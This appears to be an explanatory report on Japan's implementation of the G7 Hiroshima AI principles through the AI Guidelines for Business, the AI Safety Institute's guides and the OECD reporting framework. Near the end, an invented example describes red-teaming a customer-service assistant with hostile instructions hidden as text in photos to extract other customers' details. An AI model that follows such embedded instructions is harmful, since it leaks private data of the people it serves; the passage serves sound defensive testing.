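# How Japan applies the G7 Hiroshima AI principles at home: the AI Guidelines for Business, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Promotion Act

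## The Hiroshima texts and the Japanese documents that took them up

The Hiroshima AI Process is a negotiation on advanced artificial intelligence among the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the process that May, after the leaders' summit in Hiroshima, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or program code). By December the governments had agreed on two sets of guiding principles and a code of conduct, none of them legally binding.

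Inside Japan, the principles reach companies mainly through the AI Guidelines for Business (the Guidelines). Two ministries issue them jointly: METI, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and MIC, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Guidelines are soft law, meaning they state expected conduct but create no legally enforceable duty. Japan also has an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which publishes guides to testing AI systems, and since 2025 a statute, the AI Promotion Act. The government has issued a further guideline under Article 13 of that Act. This guideline is separate from the Guidelines, though their English names are easy to confuse.

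### What the G7 agreed in 2023

In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, the heads of government welcomed 11 Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct built on the same 11 headings, both for organisations developing advanced AI.

Both texts concern "advanced AI systems". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* uses that term for the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. The definition sets no threshold for computing power, capability or number of users, so a company with a borderline model has to judge for itself whether the model counts.

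The principles come with a short paragraph of explanation each. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns them into actions and adds detail. In brief, a developer should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the system's whole life, using internal and independent external tests, above all before release;
2. watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
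3. publish the system's capabilities, limits and appropriate and inappropriate uses, with a transparency report for each significant new release;
4. share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with industry, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies on AI governance, risk management and privacy;
6. secure the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), servers and data against intruders and insiders;
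7. where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar means so that people can recognise AI-generated content;
8. give priority to research and investment that reduce risks;
9. give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

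The actions differ a lot in how much they demand. Action 3 is fairly definite, since the reports should include details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. By comparison, it is hard to see what would breach action 9.

The Code's detail matters most under action 1, which names the risks that testing should cover: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and violations of law; threats to democracy and human rights; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The principles contain no such list. Organisations still have some discretion, since they "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The Code is softer than the principles on one point.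 Under principle 11, developers should support appropriate transparency of training datasets, whereas under action 11 transparency is only one measure they could take.

In the second step, on 1 December 2023, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four elements, which MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) also lists: a report on generative AI by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies), the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and cooperation on joint projects. The main addition was a second set of Guiding Principles, which contains 12 principles for all AI actors.

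Eleven of the 12 principles in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeat the October headings. The document applies them to all AI actors "when and as relevant and appropriate", and acknowledges that only developers of advanced AI can carry out some elements. The twelfth principle, which is new, calls on AI actors to promote trustworthy and responsible use by looking for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, training and awareness, for instance of how advanced AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. It also encourages them to share information about emerging risks. The December set therefore covers more actors, including businesses that only use a model, but all 12 principles still apply only to advanced AI.

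The G7 left open how governments should put any of this into practice. Both October texts state in the same words that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing" them "in different ways". The governments also asked organisations to follow the texts while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, so the texts were designed as something of a stopgap. They are compatible with both binding regulation and voluntary guidelines. The EU reached provisional agreement on its AI Act, which is binding law, in the same month as the ministers' meeting, whereas Japan chose a voluntary guideline. Because the G7 allowed for both, the existence of a Japanese guideline is weak evidence of Hiroshima's influence, and assessing that influence requires looking at where the guideline's contents came from.

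### What Japan already had

Much of the content is older than the Hiroshima summit. Japan proposed principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (MIC and METI, 2026) presents that proposal as the start of Japan's part in international discussions on AI. Four domestic documents followed, and *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by the METI official Iino (2024), dates them as follows.

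In July 2017 MIC issued its draft AI R&D Guidelines, with principles for people who develop AI systems. In March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which describe the society that AI should serve, based on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines, with principles for people who use AI, followed in August 2019. METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022, set goals for companies and illustrated them with hypothetical cases. A company that both built and used AI therefore had three guidelines from two ministries to consult, all written before generative AI came into wide use.

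The push to merge them came from the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body led by Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo. On 26 May 2023, days after the Hiroshima summit, the council compiled a tentative summary of AI issues. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), the council explained in it that Japan needed to discuss revising the existing guidelines in view of generative AI. The ministries acted on this, though it was not an order. The short version of the summary, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, keeps Japan's existing strategy and principles in place while taking account of the new technology and the goals agreed at Hiroshima.

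METI worked through a new Expert Group on AI Guidelines for Business, chaired by Watanabe Toshiya of the University of Tokyo, and MIC worked through its Conference toward AI Network Society, led by Sudo Osamu of Chuo University. The ministries also consulted about 100 experts from companies, research and civil society. They published a draft in December 2023, according to the timeline in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), and took public comments on it from 20 January to 19 February 2024. The two panels met jointly on 14 March. On 19 April the ministries reported the result to the AI Strategy Council and published version 1.0.

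The draft therefore appeared in the same month as the G7 framework, and its writers could build the Hiroshima texts in. They did so in a particular place. The official summary, MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), contains a map of which source fed which part:

- The basic philosophy comes from the Social Principles, adjusted to foreign principles such as the OECD's.
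- The principles for all companies, and the chapters for each role, take in MIC's two guidelines.
- The section on governance follows METI's.
- The Hiroshima texts supply the matter on advanced AI systems: one section of Part 2 and some of the chapter for developers.

The ministries also list the Hiroshima principles and Code among the foreign documents they consulted for the general principles, alongside texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and the United States. This evidence suggests that the Hiroshima texts added to a framework that was already largely Japanese.

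### Who and what the Guidelines cover

The main part of the Guidelines covers the aims and the expected conduct, and a longer appendix explains how to put that conduct into practice. The Guidelines apply to AI systems in general, which the ministries define loosely as systems that work with some degree of autonomy and contain software able to learn. "Advanced AI systems" are a narrower class, with a definition copied from the Hiroshima texts.

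The ministries assign tasks to three roles. An AI developer builds AI models and systems, or trains an existing model further. An AI provider puts an AI system into an application, product or business process and offers it to others. An AI business user uses such a system or service in its own business. One company can hold two or all three roles. The Guidelines also cover public bodies, but not private individuals who use AI outside business or those who only supply data. Whoever develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for the data.

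Ten common guiding principles apply to all three roles. Seven concern what each company does itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency, and accountability. The ministries expect companies to work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

### Why soft law

The preface to MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024) gives three reasons for choosing guidelines without legal force, which the ministries repeated in 2026. Japan hopes that AI will help with social problems such as a shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology's speed and complexity, and rules that lay down detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The ministries therefore adopted what they call a goal-based approach, in which the government states the purposes and companies choose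 the means. Companies are to match their effort to the risk, measured by how severe and how probable a harm would be.

These considerations do not carry equal weight. The hope for AI's benefits is a reason to want AI in use, but people who favour strict rules usually share that hope. The time lag is a better argument, though it counts more against detailed statutes than against general ones. Japan eventually passed a general statute, the AI Promotion Act, which also has no penalties.

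The main objection to this approach is that the rules are voluntary. A careful developer would probably have tested its model anyway, and a careless one can ignore the Guidelines without being fined. The ministries point out that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts insufficient. That risk can influence a well-known brand, but it is less of a threat to a firm whose customers never learn which model it uses.

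Liability law may also put pressure on companies to follow the Guidelines. *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026), from the law firm Kitahama Partners, describes them as increasingly a de facto standard in Japan, although they have no legal force. The firm expects companies that follow them to run a lower risk of liability after an accident, while a company that neglected to analyse its risks might have that omission held against it under ordinary contract, tort or product liability law. If courts reason this way, the Guidelines will matter even to companies unwilling to adopt them. But the firm also notes that there are extremely few precedents on harm from AI, so for now this is a forecast by practitioners.

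The ministries designed the Guidelines to address a somewhat different worry, that guidelines go out of date. They call the Guidelines a "living document" and intend to revise them as the technology and international discussions move on. In *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, the METI official Nagano (2025) put the pace at about one or two new versions a year, with no fixed schedule. The ministries have roughly kept to that pace, which few legislatures could match, with four versions between April 2024 and March 2026. The latest version covers AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal).

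Rapid revision of the Guidelines addresses the time lag, but a company that ignored version 1.0 can ignore version 1.2 just as easily. Constant revision also burdens companies that want to comply. At a meeting of METI's expert group in November 2025, the opening speaker complained that the Guidelines had become excessively bloated, according to the minutes, METI's *第七回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025). The same speaker said the Guidelines now complement the AI Promotion Act by translating its basic policy into business practice.

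### Chronology

The table's dates for the early versions of the Guidelines come from the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Its dates for the Act come from One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), according to which version 1.2 of the Guidelines was still the latest in August 2026. The date for AISI comes from the Japanese text of version 1.2, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026). The reporting framework is a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they follow the Code of Conduct.

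| Date | Step | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process | G7, under Japan's presidency |
| 30 October 2023 | 11 Guiding Principles for developers of advanced AI; Code of Conduct | G7 leaders |
| 1 December 2023 | Comprehensive Policy Framework, with 12 Guiding Principles for all AI actors | G7 digital ministers |
| 14 February 2024 | Start of AISI | Japanese government, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
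| 19 April 2024 | Guidelines, version 1.0 | MIC and METI |
| 22 November 2024 | Guidelines, version 1.01 | MIC and METI |
| December 2024 | Agreement on the reporting framework | G7 |
| February 2025 | Start of the reporting framework | OECD |
| 28 March 2025 | Guidelines, version 1.1 | MIC and METI |
| 4 June 2025 | Promulgation of the AI Promotion Act (fully in force from 1 September) | Japanese government |
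| 19 December 2025 | Article 13 guideline | AI Strategic Headquarters of the Japanese government |
| 31 March 2026 | Guidelines, version 1.2 | MIC and METI |

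## Finding which Hiroshima provisions apply to a company

The G7 addressed the Hiroshima provisions to "organizations" and "AI actors" in general, so a Japanese company has to use the Guidelines to find out which ones apply to it. The easiest way is to settle the company's role first, then decide whether its system counts as advanced, then read the matching parts. The ministries rewrote the Hiroshima passages of the Guidelines in March 2026, so advice based on version 1.1 is out of date on two important points.

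### Where the Hiroshima material sits

The main text of the Guidelines has five parts. Part 1 defines terms. Part 2 is for every company and contains the basic philosophies (A), the principles (B), the ten common guiding principles (C), the Hiroshima principles (D) and advice on governance (E). Part 3 is for AI developers, Part 4 for AI providers and Part 5 for AI business users. The appendix has matching chapters on how to carry out the tasks in each part. The ministries want each company to read Parts 1 and 2, the part for its own role and the matching chapter of the appendix. They also advise it to know the parts for neighbouring roles, because many tasks depend on information that one company passes to the next. Each task for a particular role has a code, such as D-2) i for the developer's first task under the second common guiding principle, safety.

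The Hiroshima material is in four places, which MIC and METI mark in their outline of version 1.2:

- Part 2 D has the 12 Guiding Principles for all AI actors.
- The end of Part 3 has the Code of Conduct, for developers of advanced AI systems.
- Appendix 3 C, in the chapter for developers, also covers the Code.
- Appendix 7 is a checklist, available only in Japanese, whose Hiroshima references the ministries updated for version 1.2.

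Short notes at the end of Parts 4 and 5 send providers and business users back to Part 2 D.

Most of the remaining text, including the ten common guiding principles, is based on the 2019 Social Principles, the OECD's work and the ministries' older guidelines. A company without an advanced AI system will therefore mostly read material that draws little from the Hiroshima principles.

### Settling the role

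For many companies, the hard question is whether adapting someone else's model makes them a developer. The early versions of the guidelines were unclear about this. The definition of a developer in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) covers collecting data, training a model and building the system around it, but not training an existing model further. Yet Part 3 includes advice for developers on choosing a pre-trained model to train further, while a footnote says that providers and business users who fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) should look after safety as a developer would.

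Version 1.2 settles the matter. MIC and METI added post-training to the developer's role, whether its purpose is to teach a model about a special field, to adapt it to changed conditions or to bring its behaviour into line with human intentions. They also defined training, as the process that sets or improves a model's parameters. This gives a fairly practical test, which the ministries' slides of 12 March 2026 apply to several cases:

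- A company that fine-tunes a model and supplies the resulting system is both developer and provider.
- A company that connects a model to a database, so that the model can look up documents before it answers, is doing a provider's work. So is one that only puts examples or instructions into the prompt, if it offers the result to others, since neither changes the parameters.
- A company that builds an AI system with the help of a code-writing AI and then supplies it is both business user and provider.

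Companies had asked for this change. According to MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), the minutes of its expert group's 16 February meeting, Sakuma, a member who had presented the AI Governance Association's work, welcomed it because many companies had not known which role was theirs. But Sakuma also pointed out that the developer role now covers companies ranging from those that build foundation models to those that only fine-tune them, and that the latter often lack the information to take the same precautions. Sakuma did not want new categories yet, but thought future measures should allow for these differences.

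The three roles may change. At the same meeting, an MIC official, Fujimoto, acknowledged that AI agents could leave providers with too much responsibility, and mentioned a separate role of "AI operator" as a possible remedy. For now, a company that runs an agent for its customers will find its tasks mainly in Part 4.

### Deciding whether the system is "advanced"

The Hiroshima definition of an advanced AI system is harder to apply than the roles. Besides the missing threshold, three things remain unclear.

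It is unclear how much generative AI the definition covers. In the Japanese text, the word for "most advanced" (最先端の) comes before "foundation models and generative AI systems" and could apply to the models alone. Every system that writes text would then count as advanced. The narrower reading, in which "most advanced" applies to both, is more plausible because the sentence is about the most advanced systems, but a cautious company might not want to rely on it.

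It is also unclear whether a company should judge the underlying model or the finished product when, for example, a simple booking assistant runs on a very capable model. The standard for "advanced" also rises over time, so a model that was among the best at its release can fall below it a year later. The ministries do not explain whether its developer may then stop treating it as advanced.

### How the principles connect to the Japanese ones

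In versions 1.0 and 1.1, Part 2 D was the ministries' own summary of the Hiroshima principles. The ministries added a few lines of explanation to each of the 12 and listed in brackets the domestic common guiding principles it served. A company could see, for instance, that testing an advanced model before release was a way to meet the domestic principles on safety, transparency and accountability. The table follows the Japanese text of version 1.1, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025).

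| Hiroshima principle for all AI actors | Common guiding principles |
|---|---|
| 1. Finding and reducing risks | Safety, transparency, accountability |
| 2. Vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Security, accountability |
| 3. Publishing capabilities and limits | Transparency, accountability |
| 4. Sharing information, reporting incidents | Security, transparency, accountability, innovation |
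| 5. Governance and risk policies | Privacy protection, accountability |
| 6. Security controls | Security |
| 7. Marking AI-generated content | Transparency |
| 8. Research on reducing risks | Innovation |
| 9. Work on global challenges | Innovation |
| 10. International technical standards | Innovation |
| 11. Data quality, personal data, intellectual property | Safety, fairness |
| 12. Responsible use and digital literacy | Security, education and literacy |

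Accountability comes up five times, while human-centricity and fair competition do not come up. Some of the links are a bit odd. For example, Principle 11 covers personal data protection, but the ministries linked it to safety and fairness rather than privacy, probably because the Guidelines treat the choice of training data under safety.

The English translation of version 1.0, which MIC and METI label provisional, needs careful reading. It omits accountability under principle 1, and under principles 10 and 11 it gives the links that belong to 11 and 12. The explanations are also off by one line, so this looks like a translation error rather than an earlier policy.

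The ministries seem to have dropped these links in version 1.2. In their outline, Part 2 D is the G7's own text, without brackets or explanations. The table still helps a company that organises its internal rules around the ten common guiding principles and wants to see where the Hiroshima principles fit.

### What the Code adds for developers

The ordinary tasks in Part 3 are rather general. A developer should consider how its system will perform in unexpected conditions, build in security from the start and document its work so that third parties can check it as far as possible, though the developer need not disclose all of that documentation. The Code is much more specific about testing, model weights and publication.

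Under the Code, a developer should test a system in secure environments and at several points in its life, and keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can trace them. The Code's list of dangers includes systems that lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. It also includes offensive cyber capabilities, such as helping to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The G7 adds that such cyber capabilities may also be useful for defence and may be appropriate to include. The ordinary tasks in Part 3 don't cover these dangers or self-replication.

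Under the rules on model weights, which go beyond general security, developers should store and work with weights in a secure environment with limited access, and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

Publication is perhaps the Code's largest addition to the ordinary tasks. Those tasks require a developer to inform the stakeholders concerned, through the provider if necessary, whereas under the Code it must publish the transparency reports described in action 3. The reports should cover safety evaluations, red-teaming results, significant performance limits that affect where the system is suitable, and effects such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.

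Someone who read only the main part of version 1.1 would have missed much of this. At the end of Part 3, the ministries only briefly summarized what each action added, and they put the full Code in the appendix. Under action 1, they mentioned measures against "these risks" without listing the risks. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026) has the full text at the end of Part 3, where developers are more likely to see it.

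### What changed in version 1.2

Under Part 2 D of both versions 1.0 and 1.1, businesses involved in advanced AI systems "should comply" with the listed principles. Version 1.2 changed this provision.

| Point | Version 1.1 (March 2025) | Version 1.2 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Part 2 D addresses | Businesses involved in advanced AI systems | Businesses involved in any AI system |
| What they should do | Comply with the ministries' digest, in addition to the common guiding principles | Act in line with the G7's principles for all AI actors |
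| Providers and business users | If they handle advanced AI: comply with principles 1 to 11 as appropriate, and with principle 12 | Act in line with Part 2 D, whatever the system |
| Developers of advanced AI | Should comply with the Code | "Desirable" to refer to the Code |
| Title of Appendix 3 C | Matters to comply with when developing advanced AI systems | The name of the Code |

The change to the Code is easy to misread because the marked-up Japanese file of version 1.2 runs deleted and new words together. In the clean text of version 1.1, the sentence ends in 遵守すべきである ("should comply with"). Removing those words from the version 1.2 sentence leaves 参照することが望ましい ("it is desirable to refer to"). The clean English outline supports this reading, since MIC and METI write only "See" before the name of the Code for developers of advanced AI. The new title of Appendix 3 C also drops the word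 "comply", so the change is unlikely to be a drafting accident.

The ministries have given little explanation. Their slides of March 2026 list the changes under updates on the Hiroshima AI Process, where the ministries note that they changed some of the documents referred to. That explains the change to Part 2 D, where the G7's text replaced the ministries' digest, but not the new verb for the Code, since version 1.1 already referred to the Code. MIC's minutes of the February meeting, at which the expert group discussed the draft, record no comment on the verb.

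The widening of Part 2 D changes little for companies that don't work with advanced AI systems. The ministries now address every business that deals with AI, but they do so by quoting a G7 text whose 12 principles are about advanced AI systems. For example, a company that uses a simple model to forecast demand for spare parts is now among the addressees, and the G7 encourages it to read the October principles, but there is very little in the 12 principles for it to do. One slide in the ministries' own outline still lists Part 2 D under matters related to advanced AI systems, with the old heading, which suggests that they don't want the same conduct for all AI.

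The softer wording on the Code could matter more. Neither version creates a legal duty, but customers, investors and business partners can use the Guidelines to judge developers. Under version 1.1, an advanced developer that ignored the Code fell short of the Guidelines. Under version 1.2, such a developer could read the Code, decline to publish a transparency report and still claim to follow the Guidelines. It would remain subject to the "should" of Part 2 D, which includes public reporting of capabilities and limits as a principle. But the details, such as the list of dangers to test for and the contents of the report, have become optional, and they are the most useful part of the Hiroshima texts for anyone who wants to check a developer's conduct.

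The change from "should comply" to a softer verb may be defensible because it protects small companies that adapt powerful models. Version 1.2 also confirmed that companies which only fine-tune a model are developers, so keeping "should comply" might have subjected these small companies to the entire Code, including tests they lack the staff and information to run. However, the ministries have not given this as their reason, and they could have dealt with the problem by asking less of fine-tuners alone.

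### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor downloads an open-weight language model, one whose weights the original developer has published. The vendor fine-tunes the model on old customer-service chats, connects it to product manuals and sells it as an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its client, a furniture retailer, puts the assistant on its website.

The vendor is a developer because it fine-tunes the model, and a provider because it sells the assistant as a service. The retailer is a business user. The Guidelines don't apply to shoppers who chat with the assistant, although they give both companies tasks that protect those shoppers. If the retailer later fine-tuned the model on its own chats, it would become a developer as well.

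| Company and role | Reading | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor as developer | Parts 1 to 3, Appendix 3 | Check the base model's licence, training data and authenticity; handle personal data in the chats lawfully; check for bias; keep records of the training |
| Vendor as provider | Part 4, Appendix 4 | Keep to the uses that the model's developer intended; protect privacy and security; tell the retailer about limits, faults and updates; write terms of service |
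| Retailer as business user | Parts 1, 2 and 5, Appendix 5 | Stay within the vendor's intended uses; check that the assistant works as specified; keep confidential data out where it does not belong; give shoppers a contact point |

The ministries added the authenticity check in version 1.2 to keep companies from building on maliciously altered models. This is a concern for vendors that download their models from the internet.

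Both companies should also act in line with Part 2 D, whether or not the assistant is advanced. For the retailer, this mostly means following principle 12 by making sure staff understand what the assistant can get wrong and by passing on what it learns about new risks. The vendor has more to do under principles 1 to 3, because it can change the model and knows how the model behaves.

Whether the vendor should also consult the Code depends on the meaning of "advanced", which is open to disagreement. The assistant generates text, so it counts as advanced on the widest reading. If the base model was among the strongest available, the vendor may be developing an advanced system even though it did only a small part of the training. But the G7 was writing about dangers such as nuclear risks, and is unlikely to have had in mind a tool that answers questions about sofas.

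Under version 1.1, the vendor should have complied with both Part 2 D and the Code if its system was advanced, and neither applied otherwise. Under version 1.2, Part 2 D applies whether or not the system is advanced, and this classification affects only whether it is desirable for the vendor to consult the Code. Since reading the Code takes little effort, the vendor would do well to read it either way, write down why it does or does not regard the system as advanced, and identify the actions that its own work affects.

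Only part of the Code fits the vendor's case. The vendor has no reason to guard the base model's weights, which anyone can download, but it does have reason to guard the fine-tuned weights, which may contain details from customers' chats. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests, so the vendor cannot rely only on the original developer's test results. It could reasonably repeat the tests whose results its training might have changed and, if the developer has published its results, rely on those for the rest.

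## Testing a system and reporting on it

A vendor that repeats safety tests after fine-tuning a model has to know what to test, and its customers may want evidence that it ran the tests. It can use AISI's guides to help with the testing and the OECD's reporting framework to provide the evidence, both of which are voluntary.

### AISI's guide to evaluation

The Japanese government set up AISI on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. AISI cannot compel a company to test a system or hand over results. This is consistent with the soft-law approach described in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

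AISI's main publication is the Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety of September 2024. It revised the guide in March 2025 to cover systems that handle images, and on 7 July 2026 to cover AI agents. The guide is about systems built on large language models, so it does not cover the spare-parts forecaster in the previous section.

According to AISI's summary of version 1.20 (2026), it developed the contents from six of the ten common guiding principles in the Guidelines (human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency) and consulted documents from the United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The summary mentions the Hiroshima AI Process as background but lists no Hiroshima text among these sources. Any influence from Hiroshima therefore came mostly through the common guiding principles, which themselves draw little on it.

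AISI expects the manager responsible for development to evaluate a system while the developer trains the model, and the manager responsible for provision to evaluate it when the provider builds the model into a product. It also recommends evaluation by experts inside or outside the company who were not directly involved in the work, because they can judge more objectively. Companies should repeat the evaluation during development, provision and use, at times they consider appropriate.

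For each of its "perspectives", AISI describes the state a system should reach and gives sample questions. The table's last column lists the closest actions in the Code of Conduct, a comparison that AISI does not make itself.

| Perspective | State the system should reach | Closest actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | It holds back information on terrorism and crime, and offensive language | 1 |
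| False information and manipulation | It checks facts before answering and does not steer users' decisions | 1 |
| Fairness and inclusion | Its answers are unbiased and easy to understand | 1 |
| High-risk or unintended use | Use outside its proper purpose causes no harm | 1, 2 |
| Privacy | It protects data according to their importance | 11 |
| Security | Manipulation causes no leaks, unintended changes or stoppages | 1, 6 |
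| Explainability | People can check the grounds for an answer, within technical reason | 1 |
| Robustness | It stays stable when it receives hostile prompts, garbled data or typing errors | 1 |
| Data quality | The company keeps training data in good order and knows their origin | 11 |
| Verifiability | People can check the system at every stage from training to use | 1 |
| Autonomous behaviour (agents only) | The agent does not stray from its goal | 1 |
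| Interaction with the outside (agents only) | The agent does nothing undesirable through other systems or machines | 1 |

For the two perspectives on agents, AISI collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents. One sample question is whether the company can observe and control tasks it has defined as high-risk, such as deleting files or gaining extra access rights. AISI found no risks specific to agents under data quality or verifiability. The verifiability result is a bit surprising, because an agent that works through many tools seems harder to check afterwards than a chatbot.

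The guide helps mostly with action 1, on finding and reducing risks. Repeated evaluation also helps with action 2, and a company could publish the results under action 3. Actions such as watermarking and sharing information about incidents need other measures.

AISI also covers action 1 only in part. It limits the scope to effects on a system's users and on whatever the system can reach directly, such as databases and outside services, with some allowance for indirect effects of agents. This excludes effects on society at large, although the Code's list of risks includes threats to democracy and chain reactions that could affect a city. The perspective on harmful output would cover a request for help with a biological weapon, but checking that a chatbot refuses such requests is much easier than measuring how much a capable model could help a determined expert. The sample questions on access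 rights come close to the Code's concern about models that copy themselves but don't mention it. AISI's summary also contains nothing on protecting model weights from insiders, which is part of action 6.

For a customer-service assistant, these gaps hardly matter. A developer of a frontier model would need a good deal more than this guide.

### Red-teaming and the comparison with NIST

AISI adopted a separate guide to red-teaming on 25 September 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety*, it is meant to help AI developers find and deal with weaknesses in their systems. The evaluation guide lists what to look for, and red-teaming and automated tools are two ways of looking for it. AISI surveyed several such tools for the evaluation guide, including Inspect, from the British AI Safety Institute, and Singapore's Project Moonshot. Red-teaming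 supports action 1 and provides results for the reports under action 3.

AISI also compared the Guidelines with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, publishing a part on terminology in April 2024 and a part on contents that September. The framework sorts a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A Japanese company with American customers can use the comparison to explain its work in terms they know. The comparison relates only loosely to action 10, on international technical standards, because neither document is such a standard.

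### One test of the invented assistant

Suppose the vendor's assistant lets shoppers upload photos of damaged furniture. In its 2025 revision, AISI warned that a system that resists hostile instructions in typed text may still follow the same instructions inside an image. The vendor fine-tuned its model on old customer chats, so the most obvious danger is that someone could use an image to extract other customers' details.

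The vendor writes 100 instructions that try to make the assistant reveal names, addresses or orders from the old chats. Before release, a colleague who did not help build the assistant tries them on a copy cut off from the live service, first as typed messages and then as text in photos of sofas. The vendor decides beforehand that the assistant fails if it reveals even one real customer detail.

In this example, the typed messages expose no customer details, but four of the photos do. The vendor removes customers' details from the training data, fine-tunes the model again and adds a filter for text in images. It then retests the model with both the typed messages and the photos. It records the model version, prompts, results and changes, and can show this record to the retailer. The exercise covers the perspectives on privacy, security and robustness, and most of it could be done in a few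 days.

### The questionnaire

The retailer can ask its vendor for test records, but most outsiders can't. The reporting framework, which opened on 7 February 2025, gives them reports to read. Its original version has 39 items in seven sections. MIC's guide for Japanese participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), links them to the Code as follows.

| Section | Main subjects | Actions |
|---|---|---|
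| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | Classifying risks, testing, outside expertise | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risks and information security | Data quality, privacy, intellectual property, model weights | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency about advanced AI systems | Published capabilities, limits and test results; data sources | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | Policies, staff training, records of incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
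| 5. Origin of content | Telling users about AI, labels, watermarks | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | Research on risks, joint projects | 1, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | Social benefits, digital literacy | 9 |

The questionnaire therefore covers all 11 actions, including those for which AISI's guides offer little help. For example, the OECD asks whether an organisation has a programme to detect insider threats and how it limits access to unreleased model weights. But an organisation can answer "no" and still complete the form.

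The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the full report and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process), which it describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

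The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. It does not verify the reports, so removal will probably happen only if a journalist, competitor or employee notices the discrepancy.

### Version 2.0 and the Japanese guides

Writing dozens of answers from scratch is a lot of work for a small firm. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions and replaces the free-text form with a mix of multiple choice and text. The new version also distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). It takes account of AI agents and lets organisations refer to testing tools in an OECD catalogue.

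The OECD's new roles don't quite match the Japanese ones. The vendor is an AI developer under the Guidelines, but in the OECD's terms it looks more like an application developer, and fine-tuning could arguably make it a model developer too. A middle category like application developer could ease the concern in MIC's expert group that the Japanese developer role is too broad.

Multiple choice makes answers easier to give and compare, but it may also make them less informative, because a firm that spent an afternoon on red-teaming can tick the same box as one that hired outside experts for a month. How informative the answers are will depend largely on how many firms use the text fields.

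MIC published its guide in June 2026. It explains each question's purpose, summarises how earlier participants answered and suggests what to include. MIC based it on reports under version 1.0, so some of the questions no longer match the current ones. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) covers the work inside the company and includes a worksheet that staff can pass between departments. These aids make reporting easier, but MIC's examples are so complete that a firm could write a respectable answer from them without having done much testing.

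### Who has reported

Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025, seven of them Japanese. By March 2026 there were 25, nine of them Japanese: ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The number was the same on 1 May. When version 2.0 appeared later that month, 57 organisations had promised to use it.

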